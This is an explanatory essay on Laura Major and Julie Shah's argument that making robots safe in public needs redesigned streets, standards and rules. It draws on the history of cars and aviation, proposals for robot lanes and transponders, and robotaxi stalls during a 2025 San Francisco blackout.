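# Laura Major on infrastructure, standards and rules of the road for robots

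## Why Major and Shah want to redesign the surroundings as well as the robot

Laura Major is an engineer and the chief executive of Motional, which develops self-driving taxis. In a book she wrote with the roboticist Julie Shah, and in interviews since, she has argued that making robots safe and useful in public places requires more than improving the robots. Streets, signals, shared habits, industry standards and law would have to change too, much as they did for cars and aircraft.

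Major studied at Georgia Tech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then joined Draper Laboratory as a cognitive engineer, someone who fits equipment to the way people perceive, decide and make mistakes. She designed decision aids for astronauts and military personnel, according to a podcast interview with both women, MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors* [sic]. After twelve years at Draper she ran technology at Aria Insights, which Greater Than Code's *Laura Major* describes as a tethered-drone start-up. She became Motional's chief technology officer when the company began in 2020. In September 2024 she took over from Karl Iagnemma as interim chief executive (The Robot Report, 2025), and in June 2025 the company announced that its board had confirmed her in the post (Motional, 2025). Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully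 driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that by early December 2026 Motional was carrying Uber customers in the city in fully driverless cars. Major therefore has a commercial interest in how cities receive driverless cars.

Shah directs the Interactive Robotics Group at MIT, where she develops robots that work beside people in factories and software that supports nurses and pilots. She trained in aerospace engineering and took a master's degree in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together. She and Major worked across the street from each other but did not meet until Major gave a fifteen-minute conference talk on what makers of commercial robots could learn from industrial ones. Basic Books published the book they wrote together in October 2020.

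Major and Shah (2020), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, start from a change in where robots work. Most robots so far have had narrow tasks, a controlled workplace and a human operator watching. The newer robots they have in mind drive on roads and pavements, carry deliveries through buildings and stock shop shelves, all among strangers. An old-fashioned factory arm is fast, heavy and cannot detect people, and it is acceptably safe because it stands in a cage. Without the cage, safety depends on the arm and also on who walks past, what they expect it to do, how much room they have and which rules everyone is following.

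Major and Shah's remedy is system-level design, which treats the robot, the people around it, the physical setting and the rules as a single design problem. The approach comes from aerospace. Shah told MINDWORKS that engineers can't perfect each component of a spacecraft separately and expect a good spacecraft, because the components conflict with one another. Major made a similar point about driverless cars in an interview with Publishers Weekly, saying it is impossible to predict how the separate pieces of a complex system will combine.

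### Bystanders and societal entropy

Major and Shah use "bystander" to mean a person who meets a robot without having chosen, or been trained, to use it. Major told MINDWORKS that Motional designs for passengers, for the remote operators who help a car when it gets stuck, and for bystanders such as pedestrians and other drivers. Passengers have chosen the ride and operators have been trained, but bystanders may not even realise they are dealing with a robot, since the car may be too far off, or at the wrong angle, for them to see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. They also do not know where it is going or where its blind spots are.

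They do, however, read its movements. Motional found in studies that pedestrians judge whether a car will stop partly by how it slows down and partly by the sound of its brakes, so its engineers considered making cars brake earlier and more abruptly than necessary, and even amplifying the screech. Such cues can also have unintended effects. Shah recalled an experiment in which a robot either faced straight ahead or turned its head camera to follow a person crossing the room. People whom the camera followed walked a long, odd arc around the robot. That detour would be expensive on a car assembly line, where by Shah's account half a second can decide whether a robot is worth buying.

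Even experts keep away from machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. Military pilots told Major that they stayed out of the airspace around early drones such as the Predator because the drones behaved so unlike piloted aircraft. Pedestrians on a narrow pavement have less room to retreat, but field observation suggests that they make way too. In street fieldwork summarised in *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), Pelikan and colleagues saw bystanders step aside, change pace or briefly give up their right of way so that robots could pass. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports as a recurring finding that people nearby clear space for robots that companies present as fully autonomous. In *Make Room for Robots*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot with its headlights on said that "we instinctively got out of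 its way".

These observations support Major and Shah's main point that part of what looks like a robot's competence is effort by strangers. Testing the robot on an empty pavement would not reveal that effort. The observations do not show that anyone was harmed, and people routinely step aside for each other as a courtesy.

Robots and bystanders have to do more in unpredictable places. Societal entropy is the book's measure of how unpredictable a setting is, and the higher it is, the more a robot depends on social norms. In AI and Faith's *Review of “What to Expect When You’re Expecting Robots”*, Thomas Arnold, who works on robot ethics at Tufts University, explains the idea with the example of a branch falling on a clear road. Before it falls, a car may need to know little more than the speed limit. Afterwards, the car can stop, drive over the branch or steer around it, and the speed limit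 doesn't determine which is right. That depends on whether the branch would damage the axle, how other drivers will interpret it, and whether a child is about to walk out and pick it up. Steering around the branch may mean crossing the centre line, which the law usually forbids but most human drivers would do here after checking for oncoming traffic. A car programmed with the law but not this unwritten exception would stay behind the branch.

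Entropy in physics and information theory can be calculated. Arnold describes societal entropy only as higher or lower, so the concept can rank two streets but cannot establish that one is twice as hard as the other. Researchers have since tried to score something close to it. *Walking with Robots* mentions "robotability", a measure of how welcoming a place is for robots. 360info, citing research at Monash University, also reports that robots struggle to cope with the unpredictability of cities.

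### Two cases from the factory

Shah told MINDWORKS two stories from manufacturing that explain why she and Major consider more than the robot itself. One is about accidents with industrial robots, which kill a few people every year. Typically, a worker has forced the safety door and entered the enclosure while the robot was running, so the accident appears to be the worker's own fault for ignoring the procedure.

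Shah explains why the worker forced the door without first shutting the robot down. The robot did not function properly, and someone had to keep going in and out to reset its stock. Restarting the robot took a long time, and the employer was monitoring the worker's productivity. Shah therefore regards the eventual death as predictable, and she does not think more training or another warning in the manual would prevent it.

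She explains such accidents with the "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard, such as the door, the shutdown procedure or the worker's training, is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. In Shah's factory the safeguards do not fail independently, because the slow restart and the pressure on output give the same worker a reason to defeat the door, skip the shutdown and disregard the training all at once. Suppose that each of the three fails one time in ten. An engineer who assumed they were independent would calculate that all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and would badly underestimate the danger.

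On a street, the equivalent of the forced door might be a pedestrian stepping into the road to get round a stalled delivery robot. Investigators ought to ask why the robot stalled there, how long its operator took to respond, and why the pavement was too narrow for both. If they concluded only that the pedestrian left the pavement, they would repeat the mistake about the factory worker. Preventing such accidents is harder on a street for two reasons. Bystanders have had no training, so that slice of protection is missing. And a factory owner can repair the robot, speed up the restart and relax the quota, whereas on a public street one body runs the robot, another maintains the pavement and a third writes the traffic law.

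Bystanders' caution is a weak substitute for the missing safeguard. Shah described an experiment at Georgia Tech in which researchers filled a building with smoke, set off the alarm and had a robot guide people out. Half the participants had just seen the robot malfunction and go round in circles. They followed it anyway, even into a dark closet with no exit. People on an ordinary pavement have more time and more routes to choose from than people in a staged fire, but the result still counts against any plan that relies on passers-by to notice when a robot has gone wrong. Publishers Weekly's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting Robots* (2020) quotes a warning from Major and Shah's book that the more human a machine seems, the likelier people are to rely on it inappropriately.

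The other factory example involves a delay rather than an injury. Shah estimates that final assembly takes up about half of a car plant's floor space and half of its build schedule, and people still do most of it by hand. For a long time robots could not join them there, because each one needed a cage. Collaborative robots, which can bump into a person without doing lasting harm, solved that problem but exposed another. Shah describes a mobile robot that moves around a worker on the line. When the worker steps out of position for a few moments to talk to a colleague, the robot stops, as it should, and waits for the space to clear. But everything on the line runs to a schedule, and if the robot arrives ten seconds late, the whole line has to stop.

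The robot in this story is safe but still causes more disruption than it is worth. Shah wants engineers to build robots that treat people as more than obstacles, by predicting where they will move and why, and that behave in ways the people around them can predict. A warning beep helps less than one might expect, since people sometimes stay where they are unless they understand the consequences of staying.

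Major applied the lesson to streets herself. She told MINDWORKS that robots would be "highly disruptive and a nuisance" on roads and pavements if they behaved in ways people do not understand and added nothing to what people are trying to get done. On the street they may well be worse than a nuisance, because whether a robot can stop safely there depends on where it stops. Arnold cites a Starship delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a crossing and left a person in a wheelchair stranded in the road. The robot would have passed a test that counted only collisions, because it touched no one, yet it left the person exposed to traffic. Unlike delays in a factory, which affect the firm that bought the robot, problems on the street affect strangers, and the operator may never hear of them.

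### A more capable robot or a more orderly setting

Engineers can respond to the fallen branch by building a car with better judgement about branches, axles and children. Alternatively, the city can clear branches sooner and warn approaching cars where one is lying, which lowers the entropy of the road and leaves less for the car to judge. Arnold reports that Major and Shah argue for the second approach because robots need much less common sense to be useful and safe in a setting that society has organised with its entropy in mind.

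Major and Shah want to redesign both the robot and its surroundings. Shah's laboratory works on the robot. MIT News' *What to Expect When You’re Expecting Robots* gives the example of a delivery robot that keeps a standard distance from traffic cones and lampposts and then meets someone pushing a stroller while balancing a cup of coffee. A human passer-by would see the difficulty and perhaps step aside, and Shah believes a robot could learn to do the same. But she told MIT News that the book puts "equal emphasis" on how people arrange their own lives, "from our crosswalks to our social norms". The proposals for changing the surroundings include robot lanes, transponders that let machines detect one another, and common standards.

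She didn't want to rely on the robot alone, partly because there was too little data. Game-playing programs learn from vast numbers of labelled examples or from a simulator. Shah said that no comparable data sets of human behaviour existed, and that behaviour varies by city and even by intersection, so what a robot learns in one place may not hold in another. Major expected the first robotaxis and delivery robots to appear in a few cities with heavy support from maps and infrastructure, and to spread over about ten years as they became more adaptable.

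That part of the case weakens as self-driving cars improve, because a car that can handle more has less need for a specially prepared street. Motional itself now follows what its owner, Hyundai Motor Group, calls an "AI-first" strategy built on large driving models. Improving the car is also the option most open to a company, since it has no power to change the roads. The argument about bystanders should last longer, because a car with excellent judgement can still baffle a pedestrian who cannot tell what it is about to do, and a very capable delivery robot still takes up width on a pavement.

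A harder objection to the orderly setting is that planners can produce order by restricting people. Widening a pavement and teaching pedestrians to keep out of a robot's way both make the robot's path more predictable, but only the first leaves pedestrians no worse off. Arnold wished the book had drawn more of its cases from disability, and thought it should have covered more fully which norms companies might break when collecting data to train their robots. *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, by Kalbag, quotes Emily Ackerman's CityLab essay about her own encounter. Ackerman called herself "the bystander" and wrote that "the burden of change should not rest on the user" or on that person's ability to explain what went wrong. System-level design is compatible with her demand because it counts the bystander as part of the system from the beginning, but a city could follow the method faithfully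 and still decide that it is cheapest to make pedestrians adapt.

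## What the history of cars and aircraft teaches about making rules

American cities have made pedestrians adapt to a new machine before. Major and Shah draw a more hopeful lesson from the past, that a machine becomes safe and useful in public once infrastructure and rules have developed around it. Their example, in both the MINDWORKS interview and MIT News' account of their book, is aviation, where a collision led to a national agency and better tracking of aircraft. The car is a closer match for a robot on a street because drivers had to share the road with pedestrians, but its rules took longer to settle and pedestrians gave up more.

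### How the street got its rules

In 1909 Chicago's streets had no signs, signals or crosswalks. Kling (2018), in *What are the Risks of AVs in Cities?*, describes people moving through them by custom. Children played in the roadway, traders sold goods there, and passengers waited for streetcars in the middle of it. Early motorists also had no lane lines, brake lights or stop signs, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A few states had begun to legislate, though lightly. Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901. Missouri required a driver's licence from 1903 but no test until 1952.

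Planners misjudged the effects of cars. In the 1909 Plan of Chicago, Daniel Burnham and Edward Bennett expected cars mainly to encourage good roads and revive the roadside inn. By 1920 Chicagoans owned 90,000 cars, and by 1924 they were adding more than 1,000 a week. Cities responded piecemeal. From 1915 some painted crosswalks, which most pedestrians ignored. In 1923 the Yellow Cab Company, whose taxis were stuck in traffic, installed Chicago's first automatic signals. Kling says the signals were popular, but they gave pedestrians only a short time to cross, and only at corners. A fleet operator's equipment now governed how everyone else used the street. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic ordinance that favoured cars and, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, quickly became the template for the country.

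Rules still varied from place to place, which made driving between cities awkward. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference in response to rising road deaths and conflicting laws. It produced the Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926, a model that states could choose to adopt. Highway officials and safety specialists followed with a national manual of signs, signals and markings in 1935. Congress largely did not regulate car design until 1966, the year after Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of neglecting safety in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The main federal standards took effect in 1968.

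Kansas City police began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, more than half a century before the federal government required car makers to fit seat belts. Cities don't have to follow the same order with robots, restricting pedestrians long before manufacturers.

### Who had to give way

At first, pedestrians had the stronger legal claim. The historian Peter Norton shows in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that judges, juries and police generally held motorists responsible for avoiding people on foot. In 1919 Bruce Cobb, a New York magistrate, warned that confining pedestrians to crossings might give selfish drivers "too great a sense of proprietorship in the highway". In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. In 1923 a New York judge said that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw.

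The car's promoters saw the danger to their business. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that publicity about casualties would bring "almost unbearable restrictions", and wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. Norton calls the alliance of car interests "motordom", as it called itself, and says it campaigned to change laws, social norms and engineering standards. By 1930 it had redefined the street. People routinely used "jaywalker" by then for pedestrians doing things that had once been beyond reproach, according to a University of Virginia (2006) article on Norton's research.

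Norton rejects the idea that this was a natural evolution or the choice of a democratic majority. The dates suggest a slightly more mixed history. Kansas City's arrests came before the campaigns of the 1920s, so the industry probably spread and strengthened an idea that some local officials already held. Many residents also wanted cars, and fast traffic does need some separation from people on foot, but that doesn't tell us how much of the street drivers should have had. Kling cites a 1923 study which found that Chicago's streetcars carried three quarters of passengers but made up only a tenth of the traffic. Yet 96 of the 100 projects that the city's plan commission endorsed in 1921 were street projects, and on one stretch of Michigan Avenue officials removed fourteen feet of sidewalk to add two lanes for cars. According to Kling, this happened because planners had begun asking only how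 to make driving easier.

This history is uncomfortable for Major and Shah, because they want to change nearly the same things for robots, namely laws, norms and engineering standards. Motordom practised something like system-level design, and the resulting system worked well for drivers.

### What followed the Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Major told MINDWORKS that the aircraft had flown into the same cloud, at a time when the military controlled most of the airspace and people flew more for recreation than for transport. She says the accident led to the federal aviation agency, investment in ground equipment to track aircraft, and "highways in the sky".

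Her outline is broadly right, but air traffic was more regulated than she suggests. Both aircraft were on scheduled passenger flights, and federal controllers had been directing traffic on the main air routes since 1936. The two crews had left those routes, and over the canyon no controller was responsible for keeping them apart. Investigators could not establish why the pilots failed to see each other, but possible reasons included cloud, the limited view from the cockpit and the crews' attention to the scenery. The reforms therefore extended an existing system to areas it had not covered.

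Congress paid for more radar and controllers in 1957. Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet, and Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, which MIT News incorrectly dates to 1965. The agency took charge of airspace that civil and military authorities had managed separately.

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. MIT News also lists it among the ways the agency organised the sky after the crash, but it came much later. Congress required it in 1987, after a 1986 collision over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos, and large airliners had to carry it by the end of 1993. By then controllers, radar and fixed routes had been separating aircraft for decades, so TCAS was a last defence for when they failed.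 Major similarly said that aviation added its automation in layers over decades. A city that fitted robots with transponders before anyone had authority over their routes would be starting with aviation's last layer.

### Do accidents rise before they fall?

Major also told MINDWORKS that each new generation of cockpit technology, such as electronic displays and flight management computers, brought a spike in accidents and then a steep drop. She thinks some early increase is probably unavoidable, because testing can't reveal every way people will use a complex machine.

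The Airbus A320 fits her account fairly well. It entered service in 1988 with a highly automated cockpit, and by January 1992 there had been three fatal A320 crashes. In the third, near Strasbourg, the crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far steeper. The A320 later built a good safety record, and newer generations of jets have generally crashed less often per flight than older ones. But three crashes in a small new fleet are too few to establish a trend, and radar, training and ground-proximity warnings also improved over the same decades.

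Small private aircraft fit Major's account less well. In 2010 the US National Transportation Safety Board compared light aircraft that had electronic displays with similar ones that had conventional dials. The aircraft with electronic displays had no better safety record overall, and a higher rate of fatal accidents. Their owners tended to use them for longer trips, so the displays may not be the whole cause. Still, the result suggests that the drop Major describes depends on more than the equipment. Airlines retrain every pilot for a new type of aircraft and change their procedures after an accident. Private owners get much less of that support, and bystanders on a pavement get none.

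Shah gave a more everyday example in Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* (2020). When satellite navigation was new, some drivers trusted it because it was usually right, and followed it into lakes and rivers. This became less common over about ten years. She was drawing on news stories rather than accident rates, but her example is plausible because people need time to learn when a mostly reliable machine is wrong. Someone who meets a delivery robot twice a year will learn more slowly than those drivers, who could learn from their own repeated use.

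Another reason for planners to be wary of the claim is that an operator could use it to excuse almost any bad first year. The operator ought to say beforehand what accident rate it expects, and by when. Rates can also mislead while fleets are growing. If accidents per robot halve while the number of robots rises tenfold, the city has five times as many accidents.

### Ng, Brooks and the pogo stick

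The argument over who should adapt returned with driverless cars. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher with close ties to the self-driving company Drive.ai, told The Verge that companies need not build AI that can handle someone bouncing into the road on a pogo stick. He said they should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objected. He said the industry had promised that its cars would end road deaths, and now the promise seemed to depend on everyone else changing their behaviour.

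Ng had a reasonable point, since human drivers also rely on pedestrians to be fairly sensible, and parents teach children to look before they cross. If he wanted pedestrians to do only what the law already required, he was asking for nothing new. But people use many streets in ways the law doesn't describe. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks describes an area of narrow streets with few marked crossings, where "Cars and people are viewed as equals" and people cross anywhere, settling with drivers who goes first. A car that was safe only among pedestrians who strictly obeyed the law would be less capable there than the drivers it replaced, and residents would have to give up a convention that works.

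In an earlier essay for Wired, Ng asked less of pedestrians. He wanted road crews to log their work before starting, police to have a reliable way of directing driverless cars, and cities to paint clearer lane markings. Brad Templeton, who was then working with the delivery-robot company Starship, discussed both men's essays in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. He thought developers shouldn't depend on even these modest changes, because a car that needs altered roads can run only where someone has altered them, and cities change much more slowly than software improves. One of his readers replied that small improvements to roads could save enormous amounts of AI research, and that the country had made far larger changes for ordinary cars.

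Pedestrians could lose their place on the road even if the road itself is left alone. Templeton himself imagined passengers sending the police video of people who stepped in front of their cars, until the worst offender received fifty tickets at once. He did not want streets only for cars, and thought cities could control the balance. Others have proposed physical barriers. Gizmodo Australia reported, with some scorn, that an industry official had suggested gates at street corners that would open now and then to let pedestrians cross.

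Major and Shah could answer Brooks that many of the changes they suggest make the robot give way. Shah suggested to MIT News that crossing guards might carry batons that signal nearby robots to pause while children cross. Motional's work on braking starts from the cues pedestrians already use. Shah also told MINDWORKS that in laboratory tests, teams of people and robots did worse when engineers had fixed the robot's rules in advance than when the robot could adapt to its partner. These examples put Major and Shah closer to Brooks than to Ng's position in 2018. But Shah also wants social norms to change, and she doesn't say which ones or who would bear the burden. Her position would be stronger if she separated requests to institutions, such as logging roadworks, from requests to bystanders, who may not benefit.

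### What a planner can borrow

Aviation is a good guide to how robots should deal with one another, but not to how they should deal with pedestrians. Robot operators, like airlines, are few and identifiable, and a regulator can require them to train their staff, carry compatible equipment and keep to agreed routes. Pedestrians, unlike pilots, need no licence or permission to be on a pavement, and they may be four years old, blind or drunk. Regulators keep the busiest airspace orderly partly by excluding aircraft that lack a transponder. A similar rule for pedestrians would ban anyone without a tracking device from the busiest pavements, which is harsher than any jaywalking law.

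Air traffic controllers usually keep airliners miles apart, while a pavement robot may pass within a foot of a person. Unlike an airliner, the robot can stop, although stopping in the wrong place creates a hazard. Issues in Science and Technology notes that federal authority over airspace overrides most local control of flight, whereas cities have more room to make rules for streets and pavements. Common rules for pavement robots are therefore more likely to spread as traffic codes did, first from a few cities and then through a voluntary model code, than to come from a single act of Congress.

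The history of cars is a better guide than that of aircraft to how rules should treat bystanders. It suggests writing rules about who yields before large fleets of robots arrive and their owners have a stake in the answer. Kling recommends that city task forces on driverless vehicles include people who represent pedestrians, cyclists and public transport users. Chicago's plan commission might have hesitated over those fourteen feet of Michigan Avenue if more of its members had regularly walked there.

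## Changing streets and letting robots signal to each other

Major and Shah's proposals for the street include a lane for robots and several ways for robots to exchange signals. All would lower what the book calls societal entropy, but they differ in who would pay and how much they would protect bystanders.

### Robot lanes

Major and Shah suggest that cities might give robots their own lanes, similar to bike lanes, if many of them come to share pavements with pedestrians. MIT News introduces the idea with the example of San Francisco in 2017, where delivery robots from local start-ups congested the pavements and endangered older people with disabilities. The city then strictly limited their number. A lane would let a city keep the robots while separating them from pedestrians.

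The city would have to mark or kerb off a lane and build ramps for it at each corner. It would probably pay for this, since it controls the pavement, though permit fees could recover some of the cost. Between corners, the lane would prevent robots from meeting pedestrians head-on or squeezing past them. It would help less at junctions, at bus stops and outside the customer's door, where the robot has to leave the lane to deliver. Bins, snow and parked scooters would block it as they block bike lanes.

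Pavement space is also scarce. US accessibility guidelines set a minimum clear width of four feet, about 1.2 metres, for people on foot or in wheelchairs. A Starship delivery robot is roughly 55 centimetres wide, so two would need a lane about 1.3 metres wide to pass each other. On a pavement 2.5 metres wide, that lane would take up more than half the space and leave pedestrians only the 1.2-metre minimum.

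Disabled people have the most to lose from a badly placed robot. On 21 October 2019, a Starship robot stranded Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and then a doctoral student in chemical engineering, as she crossed Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. The robot sat motionless on the far side's curb cut, the short ramp between road and pavement. In an account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, Ackerman recalls that it still hadn't moved when the walk signal was ending. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot trial less than two hours after she described the incident online, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots were back by the end of the week.

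A lane might not have helped her. The robot was in the way because it was waiting at the ramp, and a lane would have brought it to the same corner. Either a second ramp or a software rule against waiting on ramps would have kept them apart, and the software rule is much cheaper.

Supporters of sidewalk robots reply that the machines could free up space elsewhere. They argue that slow, suitcase-sized robots could take over many short deliveries from dangerous, polluting trucks (Streetsblog USA, 2022). If that happens, it is a good reason to take the robot lane from the roadway or parking that the trucks used, rather than from the pavement.

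Another reply is that changes made for robots can also help disabled people. IEEE Spectrum's *Remaking the World for Robots* describes Moxi, a hospital robot that cannot climb stairs or open every kind of door. Hospitals that want such robots might fit different door handles and organise supplies around ramps, which would also help older and disabled visitors. This argument is persuasive for ramps and doors, which robots and wheelchair users can both use, but not for pavement width, because a robot lane takes space from pedestrians.

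Issues in Science and Technology reports that by summer 2026 Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson had instead banned delivery robots from both pavements and bike lanes.

### How aircraft warn each other

Major's model for signalling between robots is TCAS, the airliner's last defence against collision. About once a second, the TCAS unit on one aircraft sends a radio interrogation, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit uses the delay before each reply to calculate distance, and the change in distance between replies to calculate closing speed. It then divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.

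When that time falls below a threshold, which depends on altitude, TCAS alerts the pilots to the other aircraft, typically 20 to 48 seconds ahead. If the two aircraft keep converging, it advises a climb or a descent, 15 to 35 seconds ahead. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units choose the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

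MIT News says TCAS charts the aircraft's path automatically, but pilots usually still have to fly it. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended, and 71 people died in the collision. A similar system for robots would need a rule for when a police officer's instruction conflicts with one sent by radio.

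Sidewalk robots can have much less time than aircraft to avoid a collision. For example, two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute, have 30 seconds before they meet, while two sidewalk robots 15 metres apart and closing at 3 metres a second have 5 seconds.

A robot at walking pace can stop within a metre or two, so five seconds is less alarming than it sounds. Precision is a bigger problem, because an error of 5 metres could place a robot in the road instead of on the pavement, while it hardly matters between aircraft 11 kilometres apart. Robots also can't pass above or below each other as aircraft can, so two that meet between a wall and a parked van need a way to determine which one backs up.

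### A transponder for every robot

Major and Shah imagine a "universal sensor" that would let robots from different manufacturers detect and communicate with each other. Each robot would need a radio, and the manufacturers would have to agree on a message format. Operators would pay for the equipment, and a public or industry body would have to test that it works across brands.

Such a system could prevent collisions between robots, though at walking pace these would mostly damage the robots and their cargo. It could help bystanders more by preventing crowding. MIT News mentions that robots might avoid an area if they sensed others nearby, so a delivery robot could take another street when three were already on the block.

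Putting transponders on robots would do little to prevent collisions with people. Suppose two robots share a block with 98 pedestrians, none of whom carries a transponder. Each robot could hit any of the pedestrians, and the robots could hit each other, which makes 197 possible collisions. The transponders would help prevent only the one between the robots. The robots would still need cameras or other sensors good enough to detect everyone else, and they could never take the absence of a signal to mean that the way was clear.

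Some enthusiasts for self-driving cars have proposed tagging pedestrians so that cars can detect them. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, a study of British road rules, point out that a car may fail to detect someone without a tag. If half of pedestrians carried tags, the cars would still need sensors good enough to detect the other half unaided. Tennant and colleagues also worry that authorities might class untagged people as "vulnerable" and exclude them from some roads.

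### Crossings and the guard's baton

Major also told MINDWORKS that robots might negotiate which one goes first at an intersection, or when it is safe for a robot to use a crosswalk. If the robots already had a shared radio, this would mainly require extra software and an agreed rule. Two robots approaching the same ramp could exchange their arrival times and let the earlier one go, with a fixed tie-break like the one in TCAS. That would prevent them from both waiting or both setting off at once.

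Messages can get lost, so a robot that receives no reply would have to behave as if no agreement existed. Companies might also be tempted to program their robots to claim priority too often. And an agreement between two robots doesn't bind a cyclist coming round the corner, and both robots may have to give way to that cyclist.

Shah's baton for crossing guards, which would signal nearby robots to pause, deals more directly with bystanders. A school or city would buy the batons, which should be fairly cheap, and robot makers would install the receivers. The baton has a clear advantage over tagging pedestrians because one trained adult carries the device and the children don't need one.

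The baton would not work with a flat battery or on a robot without a receiver, so robots would still have to stop for children when no guard was present. Someone could copy the signal to halt robots as a prank or to rob them, so the baton would need some form of authentication. Pausing can also be the wrong response, because a robot that stopped on a curb cut would block a child in a wheelchair, as the Starship robot blocked Ackerman. A better signal would tell robots to clear the crossing and its ramps, then wait.

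### What exists in 2026

Vehicle-to-everything radio, or V2X, is something like a universal transponder for cars. It lets a car broadcast its position and speed to other cars, and lets a traffic signal broadcast whether it is red or green. The US government set aside radio spectrum for it in 1999. In 2017 the government proposed requiring car-to-car radios in new vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2024 the Department of Transportation set a goal of equipping a quarter of the signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, but coverage so far is patchy. In summer 2026 Issues in Science and Technology still described robotaxis communicating with traffic signals as something that might happen.

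Car-to-car radio is hard to introduce because early buyers get little from it. If one car in ten has the radio and cars meet at random, only one meeting in a hundred is between two equipped cars. Links from traffic signals to cars are easier to introduce gradually, since each equipped car benefits at every equipped signal.

Self-driving cars depend on their surroundings even without such links. Tennant and colleagues argue that self-driving cars will not change transport much unless the world adjusts to them, as it did to earlier cars. Citing research by Tennant and Stilgoe, they report that some developers admit their systems may need changes to infrastructure or other people's behaviour to work safely. They expected pressure for dedicated road space, digital links and pedestrians who are easier to detect.

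Five years later, robotaxis have spread with little of that special construction. They rely instead on ordinary traffic signals, mobile networks and remote staff, so their dependence is harder to notice until something breaks.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. As the outage continued, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited where they were, some in the middle of intersections.

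The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that nearly 1,600 cars stalled. Issues in Science and Technology reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve 64 cars by hand.

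SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Major had anticipated the basic situation. She told MINDWORKS that a remote operator should step in when, for example, a car reaches an intersection where the light is out and a police officer is directing traffic. Remote help works when one signal fails, but a queue can grow quickly when many do. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were on duty, each request took a minute and 100 requests arrived every minute, 300 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car would wait more than four minutes for an answer. Each waiting car might also block others, which would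 then need help too.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because Waymo's engineers had decided how often a car should ask for help. The company said it had adopted the confirmation checks early on out of caution and was now revising them for a larger fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when a car is most likely to be unsure.

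The blackout is poor evidence for connected traffic signals, since a signal that has lost power cannot broadcast either unless it has a battery. Batteries at major intersections would be more useful than connected signals, and they would help human drivers too. The blackout is better evidence for letting robots negotiate with each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. He thought this would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo would not need a universal standard to fix that, because all the cars were its own.

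Direct radio between cars could also keep working when mobile networks fail. Smith pointed out that if the outage had taken down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help.

Later incidents suggest that the problem extends beyond dark traffic signals. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the holiday. In November, the company paused service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Human drivers also get stuck in floods, but the robotaxis in a fleet all run the same software, so if one cannot handle a condition, the rest probably can't either, and they may all meet it within the same hour. Issues in Science and Technology compares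 the need for fleet-wide rules to the backup requirements that regulators impose on telephone companies.

### Major's forecast and Motional's record

Around the time the book came out, Major told MINDWORKS that she expected the first well-supported local services in about three years and wider use in about ten.

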